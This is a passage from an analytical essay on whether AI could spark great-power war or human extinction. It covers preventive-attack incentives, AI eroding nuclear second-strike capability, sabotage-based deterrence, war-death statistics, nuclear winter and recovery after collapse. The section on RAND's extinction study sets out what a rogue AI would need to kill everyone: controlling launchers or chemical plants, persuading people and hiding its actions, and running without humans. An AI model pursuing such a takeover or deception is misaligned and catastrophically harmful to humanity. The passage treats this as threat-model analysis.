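Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack. If the laggard's leaders count a nuclear reply as a loss of 100, ten times the value of holding the stakes forever, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of a reply is above 3%. The figure of 100 is invented, but with any very large loss, attacking makes sense only if the leaders are almost sure of escaping retaliation.

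### Four beliefs behind a preventive attack

In practice, AI gives a government a reason to attack a rival only if the government believes that the rival's lead will be decisive, that it can foresee that lead, that an attack would prevent it, and that its own country would survive the response.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument about a decisive lead in AI. It argues that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage, because a rival with superintelligence would threaten their survival whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it.

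Thirty years after his article, Fearon took the opposite view in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, would give its owner a decisive military advantage over a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon writes that a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, than a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. An AI breakthrough might therefore hardly change the odds. If they stayed at 50% in the worked example, waiting would be worth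 4.6 and fighting 4.0.

North Korea shows that a poor state can avoid conquest, but not that it can keep its influence. The Soviet Union lost its empire and then broke up despite having thousands of nuclear weapons. Fearon's argument may not do much to reassure a government that fears a bad peace. But Soviet leaders did not start a preventive war against the West as their country declined, which suggests that the incentive to do so is easier to resist than the model implies.

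Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the lead would build gradually. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and a working factory or weapon. If he is right, the shift would resemble the ten small steps rather than the single jump, and bargaining could keep up with it. Whether the lead would come gradually or suddenly seems to be the most important disagreement in the debate, and nobody can settle it by studying nuclear history.

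States would also struggle to tell who was ahead. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. But states sometimes go to war on poor intelligence, as the United States did in 2003 when it invaded Iraq largely to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the technology's real capabilities. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period when nobody knows how far anyone has got, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. That would require rivals to be willing to show each other their progress, and they have good reason not to in a close race.

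A state that is behind in AI could attack the front-runner's programme, but might only delay it. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations and researchers. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of such sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Past sabotage of nuclear programmes has had mixed results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Germany's programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea built its weapons anyway, and Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost. Sabotage can evidently buy time, which might be enough for a lagging state that expects to catch up. But such a state may prefer to steal from its rival's laboratories rather than attack them. Mueller suggests that China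 might let American companies reach AGI first and then try to put it to better use.

The last belief, that the attacker would survive, depends on the kind of attack. It would be obvious who had launched missile strikes on American or Chinese data centres, and the strikes could lead to nuclear war. A corrupted training run or a fire at a substation might never be traced to the attacker. Mueller points out that attacks small enough to deny may also do less damage, so a government would usually have to accept either more risk or less effect.

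The worked example assumes that the worst result of waiting is losing the stakes. Leaders who fear something worse might attack despite the danger of retaliation. If leaders see only a 5% chance of a nuclear reply to an attack, attacking is worth −1.0 and waiting 1.0, so they hold back. But if they also see a 10% chance that the rival's AI will destroy their country in the next period, and again count that loss as 100, the value of waiting falls to −8.0. Attacking then looks better if it would remove that danger. Mueller compares Chinese leaders who might face a decisive loss in the AI race with Japan's leaders in 1941, who attacked a much stronger country out of strategic desperation.

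In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) weighed these pressures in three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but higher if a state had a monopoly on AGI and wanted to keep it than if a laggard wanted to prevent one. Fearon's logic also applies to the monopolist, which will lose power once others catch up and may be strong enough in the meantime to attack with acceptable losses. Their finding is a judgement about politics rather than a measured frequency. The closest precedent is somewhat reassuring. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans called for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but President Truman rejected the idea.

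### Whether AI could remove the threat of retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. States protect it by hiding missiles in submarines and on trucks, and by building command systems that can still send orders after an attack. A state that could find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons would have much less to fear from a war.

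AI might help with each part of that task. Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is vast and noisy, but AI could combine faint signals from many sonar arrays, drones and satellites to locate them. It could also search satellite images continuously for mobile launchers and track them between hiding places. It could help missile defences tell warheads from decoys, and it could hack command systems so that the surviving weapons never received an order to fire.

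In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a Foreign Affairs article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examine whether AI will give states these capabilities. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing her interview with them on the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote that AI's effect on nuclear deterrence may be the most important question in geopolitics. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could upset the nuclear balance. A successful first strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours, leaving the defender at the attacker's mercy.

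We can calculate how good the attacker would have to be by assuming that a country has 100 hidden launchers with one missile each, and that the attacker's chances against each launcher are independent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Share of surviving missiles that defences stop | Chance that at least one missile arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 63% |
| 99.9% | None | 10% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% |
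| 99.9% | 90% | 1% |

Only the last row falls below 3%, the threshold at which an attack became worthwhile in the earlier example. An excellent first strike combined with good missile defences might be enough, but a very good strike alone is not, nor is a good strike backed by good defences. The assumption of independence may overstate the difficulty, because a sensor that can find one launcher can probably find the others. But it also leaves out the risk that a single decoy or software fault could defeat the whole attack.

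Fearon's 2025 essay is mainly about whether anyone could know such numbers. A first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse it on the real target. He draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining data from all the sensors may be intractable for any computer, and that decoys can make the problem arbitrarily harder.

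The defender could also adapt. It could disconnect command systems from outside networks and use paper codes. It could move its submarines from the open ocean to large lakes, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow. Against a near-perfect missile shield, it could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

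These countermeasures take time, and a fast AI breakthrough might leave little. A new class of submarine can take more than ten years to design and build. Several of the quicker remedies would also make war more likely in other ways. For example, a government that fears losing its missiles may decide to launch them at the first warning of an attack, even though the warning could be false. Fearon expects governments to succeed in restoring second-strike capability, but acknowledges that doing so could bring its own dangers.

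Fearon thinks that few leaders would calmly plan a first strike, and that the greater risk is mutual fear in a crisis. His 1995 article shows how such fear could lead to war. If whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time, and war costs each side 0.1 of the stakes, then striking first is worth 0.6 of the stakes to either side. No division can give both sides that much, so at least one always has a reason to attack. Reliable retaliation solves this problem by making the cost of war far larger than the stakes. If AI made both sides doubt their ability to retaliate, the problem would return. Even then, Fearon expects a first-strike advantage to aggravate other causes of war more often than it starts a war by itself.

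### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to turn the temptation to attack AI projects into a source of stability. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state tried to build superintelligence and dominate the others, they would disable its project, starting with covert sabotage of training runs, then moving on to open cyberattacks, and striking data centres only as a last resort. Each state would know this in advance, so none would try. In the worked example, the threat would prevent the breakthrough, and the laggard would never have to choose between a war and a bad peace.

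According to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, stability would require clear rules for escalation and enough transparency for states to see what their rivals are building. The newsletter also recommends that states build data centres away from cities, presumably so that a strike on one would not kill many people and provoke a wider war.

Mazarr rejects the comparison with the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would require both sides to stay ready to do so. With no clear threshold for a strike, each would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoia. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state might also respond to the threat by racing faster, hoping to reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it.

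*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies a further weakness. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a state that wanted to uphold deterrence would have to risk a nuclear war over a data centre. Companies already have reason to protect their systems from criminals and spies, so ordinary security improvements would first weaken the options least likely to start a war.

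Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they saw a rival's project as an imminent threat to their survival, and that the right measures could make the standoff more stable. The prediction about sabotage is more convincing than the claim about stability. States have sabotaged dangerous programmes before, but in the cases that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites, none of the targets could have answered with a nuclear attack on the saboteur's homeland, as both China and the United States could.

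Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make their AI industries and societies hard to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, so that rivals would gain less by attacking it. But MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, so a government can't fully pursue both MAIM and resilience. Resilience is the better choice if AI advances gradually and countries that fall behind can accept the result. If those countries expect a sudden and decisive breakthrough, hardening data centres removes their milder options for stopping it just when they most want to act.

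Fearon's original article also suggests that a rising state could avoid a preventive war by giving away some of its new strength. In earlier centuries, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the incentive for one. Mueller mentions joint development and technology exchange between American and Chinese companies as possible equivalents for AI. If sharing limited the front-runner's chance of winning to 55% in the worked example, the laggard would have no reason to attack. However, sharing would also improve the rival's ability to attack, and the more decisive a government expects its breakthrough to be, the less willing it will be to share it.

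## How many people a war could kill

Nearly all wars, whatever their cause, kill a tiny share of humanity. A war over AI, or one that AI started by mistake, would have to grow far beyond the usual size to become a global catastrophe. Past wars are the only direct evidence of how often wars grow that large. They provide little evidence about nuclear war, because the only nuclear attacks were the two on Japan in 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

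### The distribution of war deaths

Unlike people's heights, the death tolls of wars don't cluster around an average. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) restates a power-law fit, first published in 2018, that covers 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The smallest killed 1,000 people in battle, the minimum for inclusion, and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16,634,907. Clauset illustrates the distribution with heights. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be only 17 centimetres tall.

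A power law is a distribution in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls as that size raised to a fixed negative power. In Clauset's fit, the probability of a war of exactly size x is proportional to x to the power of −1.53, for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Summing over all larger sizes reduces the exponent by one, so for a war above that threshold:

P(at least x battle deaths) = (x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

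The formula depends only on the ratio between the larger death toll and the current one. A war that has killed 10,000 soldiers has a 69% chance of reaching 20,000, because 2 to the power of −0.53 is 0.69. A war that has killed 10 million has the same chance of reaching 20 million. The next table applies the formula to a war that has already caused as many battle deaths as the Second World War and shows its chance of reaching larger tolls.

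| Battle deaths | Multiple of the Second World War | Chance of growing at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 2 | 69% |
| 166 million | 10 | 30% |
| 800 million (10% of humanity) | 48 | 13% |
| 4 billion | 240 | 5% |
| 8 billion (roughly everyone) | 480 | 4% |

Clauset estimates a 43% chance of at least one war as large as the Second World War in any 100 years, or roughly 0.6 such wars per century. Multiplying this rate by the 4% chance that such a war kills everyone gives about a 2% chance of extinction by war per century. Varying the fitted curve's exponent within its statistical error of plus or minus 0.07 changes the 4% to between 2.5% and 6%. This range covers only the error in fitting the curve, and the curve may be the wrong one to use for wars this large.

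### Why the extrapolation may fail

The fit is based on 51 wars, none larger than the Second World War. Applying it to a war that kills everyone means extrapolating to a size 480 times greater than any war in the data.

At the end of the table, the formula gives a war that has killed half of humanity a 69% chance of going on to kill the other half, which is hard to believe. The survivors would include most of the people who live furthest from any target, and the armies doing the killing would have lost their factories and much of their own population. The 4% figure also includes all the probability the formula assigns to wars that kill more people than exist, such as 10 or 20 billion. It is therefore probably too high as an estimate of the chance of extinction from wars like those of the past.

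But the extrapolation may also understate the danger. Clauset's data leave out most civilian deaths. Including civilians, the Second World War killed around 75 million people, so a war would need to be only about 107 times as deadly to kill everyone. If total deaths followed the same power law, the chance would be 8% instead of 4%. Nuclear weapons can also kill as many people within hours as earlier armies killed in years, and the data don't reflect what a large arsenal would do.

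Large wars may also have become less frequent. Clauset counts 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths from 1823 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003. This "long peace" could be luck, although many people credit nuclear deterrence, trade or democracy. In simulations where the underlying risk of war never changed, a period at least as quiet occurred 62% of the time. The peace would have to last about another century to be statistically distinguishable from luck. Clauset can rule out a dramatic change, but not that the world has become somewhat safer. Sixty years without a great-power war are also weak evidence that deterrence would survive a large shift in AI capabilities.

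In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) account for the fact that a war cannot kill more people than exist. They collected 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths between AD 1 and 2015, counting civilian deaths and including civil wars and the mass killings of the worst dictatorships. Their fits correspond to exponents between −0.63 and −0.67, which is fairly close to Clauset's −0.53 given how different the data are.

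With any exponent between 0 and −1, the mathematical average is infinite. In Clauset's fit, a war ten times larger is about 0.3 times as likely, so it adds three times as much to the average, and the total never settles. Cirillo and Taleb point out that an infinite average would make human annihilation only a matter of time. The real average must be finite, since the world had 7.2 billion people when they wrote. Their solution is to stretch the scale with the function

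φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y) / (H − L))

where Y is the number of deaths, H is the world population and L is a small lower limit. The function barely changes a conflict that kills 1% of humanity. It turns a toll of half the population into 69% of H, a toll of 90% into 230% of H, and a toll of everyone into infinity. They fitted a distribution with an unlimited tail to the stretched numbers and then converted the result back to real deaths.

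This gave them an estimate of the true average, which they call the shadow mean, that includes disasters too rare to have appeared in the record. They scaled each conflict's death toll to the 2015 world population and looked at those above 145,000. The historical average was 17.7 million deaths, and the shadow mean was about twice as high, at 36.9 million. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a later book by Taleb that includes a chapter on war written with Cirillo, puts the likely ratio at three or more. The historical average therefore probably understates how deadly future conflicts will be on average, because the worst possible conflicts haven't happened.

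Under the bounded method, a conflict that had killed half of humanity would have roughly an 11% chance of going on to kill all but one person, compared with a 69% chance of killing everyone under the plain power law. The bounded estimate is an improvement, but no evidence supports either number. The 11% comes from the shape of the stretching function, which Cirillo and Taleb chose because it made the mathematics workable. The largest share of the world's population killed by any conflict in their data is 19%, in China's Three Kingdoms period, which lasted for decades and has a very uncertain death toll.

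War statistics therefore give good reason to expect that some future war could be several times worse than the Second World War. They can't show whether a war could kill everyone, because that depends on what particular weapons can do.

### Nuclear winter

The nine nuclear-armed states have more than 12,000 warheads. Even in a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, the explosions would probably kill hundreds of millions of people rather than billions, because most people live far from any likely target. Radioactive fallout would also kill many people, mostly downwind of the explosions. The greatest threat to people in countries outside the war is nuclear winter, global cooling caused by soot from burning cities.

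Nuclear explosions ignite buildings, fuel and plastics across a city. If the fires merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire that draws in air from all sides, the rising hot air can carry soot more than 10 kilometres up into the stratosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but there is no rain in the stratosphere. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the air around it and rises further. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. The ground cools, rainfall declines and growing seasons shorten.

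Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), in Nature Food, combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They modelled six amounts of soot, five from wars between India and Pakistan and one from a war between the United States and Russia. Four of these six scenarios show the range. A teragram is a million tonnes, and a kiloton is the explosive energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

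| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teragrams | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 teragrams | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 teragrams | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 teragrams | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

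World calorie production fell by about 7% over the first five years in the smallest scenario and by about 90% within three or four years in the largest. In every row, famine kills far more people than the bombs. Even in the last row, direct deaths amount to only about 5% of humanity, so it would take deaths from famine for a nuclear war to reach the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

The death tolls depend on what people do as well as on the climate. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop, which is pessimistic for countries that import much of their food. They also assumed that each country would distribute its food so that as many people as possible got just enough to survive, which seems optimistic for a starving country with a shattered government. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, and people could eat grain that now feeds animals. Xia and colleagues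 considered some of these measures and found that they help much less in the larger scenarios.

Even in the worst case in the table, around a billion people are still alive two years after the war. Australia and New Zealand do comparatively well in the models because the surrounding ocean moderates the cooling and both countries produce far more food than their people need. On these figures, the famine alone would not kill everyone, though whether such places could keep going for decades is a separate question about recovery.

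The strongest objection to the estimates is that much less soot might reach the stratosphere than assumed. The amount is the product of five factors: the number of cities that burn, the area burned in each, the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that becomes soot, and the share of the soot that rises high enough. If the best guess is 5 teragrams and each factor could be half or double its estimated value, the answer could lie anywhere from 0.16 to 160 teragrams. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, but modest uncertainty in each factor still makes the total very uncertain.

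Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) simulated fires from a war like the one in the first row, with 100 small weapons, and found that only around a twentieth of the soot rose high enough to stay aloft. They concluded that such a war would be unlikely to cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen, three of Xia's co-authors whose research underlies many of the higher estimates, replied that the team had modelled a part of suburban Atlanta with much less to burn than a dense South Asian city. They also objected that the simulation stopped after less than an hour, but the Los Alamos team stood by its result.

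Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020) reached a conclusion between the two. In their simulations, smoke rose high enough to cool the climate for several years when fuel was dense, but when it was sparse, most of the smoke stayed low and rain removed it. The dispute is therefore partly about how much fuel real cities contain, which researchers could measure better than they have.

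History offers some evidence for each side. Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not, so a nuclear weapon doesn't always start one. In 1991, Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that the smoke might disrupt the climate far away, but it stayed too low to do so. However, smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 did reach the stratosphere, and sunlight then lifted it much higher, as nuclear winter models predict. Those fires involved at most about a million tonnes of smoke, only a small part of which was black soot.

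*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a 2025 US National Academies report requested by Congress, traced the causal chain from weapons and targets to fires, smoke plumes, climate, ecosystems and society. The committee took the possibility of severe global effects seriously, but it found important gaps in data and modelling and did not settle on one figure for soot or deaths. It called for more research, including better information on what would burn in cities and comparisons between different groups' models. The report does not endorse the 5 billion figure, nor does it support the view that the Los Alamos work settled the question.

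The death toll would depend as much on targeting as on physics. The largest scenario uses 4,400 weapons, more than the United States and Russia together now keep deployed on missiles and at bomber bases. Military planners would aim many of those deployed weapons at missile silos and other targets with little to burn. A war fought mostly against silos would produce much less soot than one fought against cities. AI could make attacks on cities more or less likely. More accurate targeting might spare cities, whereas uncontrolled escalation might end with both sides firing all their remaining weapons at them.

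The dispute over soot is mostly about whether a nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, and for whom. The 100-weapon war would kill about 280 million people with 5 teragrams of soot, and about 27 million with almost none. In the largest war, the amount of soot could determine whether most of humanity dies or the disaster is concentrated in the countries that fought. Neither side's central estimates lead to extinction, though such a severe climate shock would make rebuilding harder.

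### What limits pathogens and autonomous weapons

A weapon could cause extinction only if it reached even the most remote people. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, people would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it in time.

Of all weapons, engineered pathogens come closest to meeting these conditions. Unlike a bomb, which kills people within a certain distance, a contagious disease spreads by itself, so the number of deaths has no fixed relation to the amount of pathogen released. AI might let more people design dangerous organisms, or let a state's weapons programme design worse ones.

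An epidemic has to spread from person to person, and people can interrupt that spread. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa kept infected ships out, and the territory recorded no deaths from the disease. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where the authorities let an infected ship dock, about a fifth of the population died. Isolation on that scale is hard to maintain, but some communities would manage it, and others already live in near isolation. People also vary in their resistance to any disease, and doctors would work on treatments.

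To kill everyone, a disease would have to reach every isolated community, just as an attacker would have to find every hidden missile launcher to destroy them all. Each additional community makes this harder, although a disease able to reach one remote island could probably reach similar ones, and a single tiny settlement might not survive for long alone.

A government at war has a further reason not to use a contagious weapon, since the disease could spread to its own people. Such a weapon is therefore of little use for winning a war, but a regime facing destruction might still threaten to use one, and a secret programme can leak. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and in 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The outbreak spread no further because anthrax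 rarely passes from person to person. A highly contagious pathogen might keep spreading after a leak, though a war causing a terrible pandemic this way is much easier to imagine than one causing human extinction.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, don't reproduce. Somebody has to build each one, supply it with energy, move it within range and help it find targets. Ukraine says it produced about 2 million drones in 2024. At that rate, making one for every person on Earth would take 4,000 years. A thousandfold increase in production would cut this to four years, but killing everyone with that many drones would require each one to kill somebody, which is far from true of drones in Ukraine.

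Such weapons could still let a small group commit a massacre that once required thousands of willing soldiers. But a war that killed most people would also destroy the mines, factories and power stations needed to make more weapons. This limit would disappear only if machines could run the whole supply chain without people, which requires far more than the ability to fight.

### RAND's extinction study

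RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined the same limits. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

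They tried to prove themselves wrong by examining how an AI might exploit nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change, including deliberate changes to the climate, to kill everyone. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to. They didn't count a collapse of society or the death of billions as extinction.

They judged that nuclear war would most likely not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. There aren't enough warheads to aim at everyone or to contaminate all usable farmland. Fires in even the most fuel-rich places would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, though that smaller amount could still be more than humans could survive. Their judgment agrees with the famine models, in which many people survive the largest war anyone has simulated in detail.

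Vermeer's team considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

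Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, produced the most surprising result. A few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. These gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. To make that much, somebody would have to hide a vast chemical industry from international monitoring for long enough. The team didn't expect ordinary global warming to cause extinction, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles.

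According to Vermeer, an AI would need four capabilities to succeed by any of these means:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep operating without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

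The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four capabilities would fail. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

An ordinary war between states is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than to kill everyone directly. Governments fight to gain or protect something, and hardly any would want to kill their own people along with everyone else. Armies have spent decades preparing for nuclear war, but RAND judged it the least capable of the three methods of causing extinction. The other two need somebody who is determined to carry on after most of humanity is dead, and no war aim would give anyone a reason to do that.

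Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that Vermeer's team gave too little weight to an AI that had already taken control. Such an AI would not need to hide, and it would have unlimited time to find any isolated community that escaped the first disaster. The objection has force because dispersal protects people much less well against an enemy that controls the world and keeps looking for them than against a single blow. However, the objection also makes taking control the difficult step, rather than killing people, and the four capabilities do not indicate how hard that would be.

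RAND's method also sets a high bar for identifying a threat, so failing to find a conclusive one doesn't rule one out. The team judged that nuclear war would "most likely" leave survivors, which allows for the possibility that models of fire and climate are badly wrong.

### The Lancet Commission's classification

In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of experts convened by the medical journal, identified 17 catastrophic threats. It put nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI in its highest category of danger, and CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that these were the only two it considered a risk of extinction.

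The Commission started from health rather than extinction. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, it defined threats as the largest causes of future health loss that policy could reduce. It measured them in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, it calculated the difference in expected DALYs from 2025 to 2100 between a plausible best scenario and a plausible worst one. It then arranged the results as a pyramid, with threats that could cause human extinction by 2100 at the top. Below them are major catastrophic threats, each forecast to cause more than a billion DALYs, followed by the wider range of causes of ill health.

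Nuclear conflict and AI are in the top category because they could lead to extinction, however unlikely that is. Lost health alone can't explain their ranking. CNN puts the toll of malicious AI at about 10.4 billion DALYs, roughly the same as for natural pandemics and for obesity, and obesity isn't considered an extinction threat. The count also stops at 2100, so it leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

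*Omenirea riscă să dispară în următorii 75 de ani*, a Romanian report by HotNews.ro based on The Guardian's coverage, says that a nuclear war could put enough particles into the atmosphere to block sunlight and cause famine, and that people could use AI to create biological weapons. The Commission considers both events unlikely. CNN adds that the forecasters who worked with the Commission disagreed widely on the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that the AI estimates are theoretical because no malicious use of AI has yet caused a global disaster.

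Correio do Estado's *Especialistas identificam 17 ameaças catastróficas à saúde humana*, a Brazilian report, states that preventive action on nuclear conflict could avoid about 133 million deaths and 9.35 billion disability-adjusted life years by the end of the century. The deaths figure is an expected value, which combines the chance of a war with the number of people it would kill, so it isn't the toll of a particular war. A 2.5-percentage-point cut in the chance of a war that would kill 5.3 billion people would avoid about 133 million expected deaths, as would a 50-point cut in the chance of one that would kill 266 million.

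Vermeer's team at RAND and the Commission judged nuclear war by different standards, which is why their conclusions appear to contradict each other. Vermeer's team asked whether the war would kill everyone and decided that it most likely would not. The Commission asked whether a threat had the potential to kill everyone, a weaker claim that a small chance of a much worse famine could support. The largest famine estimate leaves about a billion people alive, so extinction by this path would require either a harsher winter than Xia and colleagues modelled or a second process that kills the survivors.

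RAND and the Commission are closer on pathogens. Both see biological weapons as the most plausible way for AI to contribute to killing everyone, although RAND considered an AI with its own objective and the Commission was concerned with people who misuse AI. A human attacker would lack at least one of RAND's four requirements, the ability to continue without human support. Unless the first attack reached every isolated community, the attacker would probably cause a global catastrophe and then die in it or lose the means to continue.

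## Whether survivors of a collapse would recover

In the famine models for the largest nuclear war, about a billion people survive. For the war not to be an existential catastrophe, enough of them would have to live through the first few decades, and later generations would have to rebuild industry, which could take centuries. Even then, the society they built might be so cruel or unfree that the outcome would still be an existential catastrophe.

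Success at one stage is only weak evidence of success at the next. Survivors could live as subsistence farmers for thousands of years without ever making a microchip, and a society that did make microchips could still be a dictatorship. There is little research on recovery, and most of it concerns survival. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Wiblin and Harris (2021) introduce Rodriguez as perhaps the person who has spent the most time on whether humanity would die out after a collapse.

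### Survival in the first generation

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez (2020) estimated the chance that a collapse would lead "fairly directly" to extinction, by which she seems to mean within a generation. Her definition of collapse requires nearly all of the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government to fail for more than six months. She considered three catastrophes of increasing size.

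| People killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling, perhaps a lingering disease | "Fairly unlikely" |

A commenter on the post read "very unlikely" as 1% to 10%. Rodriguez adds 10 to 20 percentage points for the extra problems that 800,000 survivors would face. Her best guess is that the number of survivors would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than not. She reports spending five to ten hours on survival without modern food, water and power, and three hours or less on most other parts. The estimates are informed guesses, and nobody seems to have produced much better ones.

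She is optimistic mainly because she thinks survivors could feed themselves. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expects that at least a tenth of them could continue. She cites estimates that the Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers or up to three billion subsistence farmers. Everyone else would live on leftover supplies while learning to farm or fish, during what she calls a "grace period", a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. In a nuclear winter, she expects farming to remain possible in parts of the Southern Hemisphere and the worst of the cold to pass within ten years.

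Estimates of the grace period differ a lot. In her post, Rodriguez thinks supplies would last billions of survivors several months to a year, but in the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, she says the world's grain would last a week or two. A commenter accepted her figure of about seven months for strictly rationed food if the disaster came at the end of the year, but thought the food would last about half as long if the disaster came just before the northern harvest. There would be enough of even the scarcest supplies to last 800,000 people 50 years, but most of the food would spoil before then.

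Learning to live off the land is difficult. More than 100 men of the Franklin Expedition, well equipped by the standards of the 1840s, died in a part of the Arctic where Inuit had lived for centuries. Rodriguez checked a best-selling survival handbook for the skills that several such expeditions had failed to master, and found almost all of them. Survivors would need practice as well as instructions, but they would also have matches, knives and, in many places, neighbours who already farm.

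If civilisation did collapse after losing half its people, she expects fighting over supplies to cut the four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. The fighting would then mostly stop, because there would be enough supplies for everyone left. One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that half as many people would need half as much food and could keep the better half of the farms, power plants and oil wells. Another replied that workers would stay at home during a pandemic that deadly, so industry could stop even with every machine intact.

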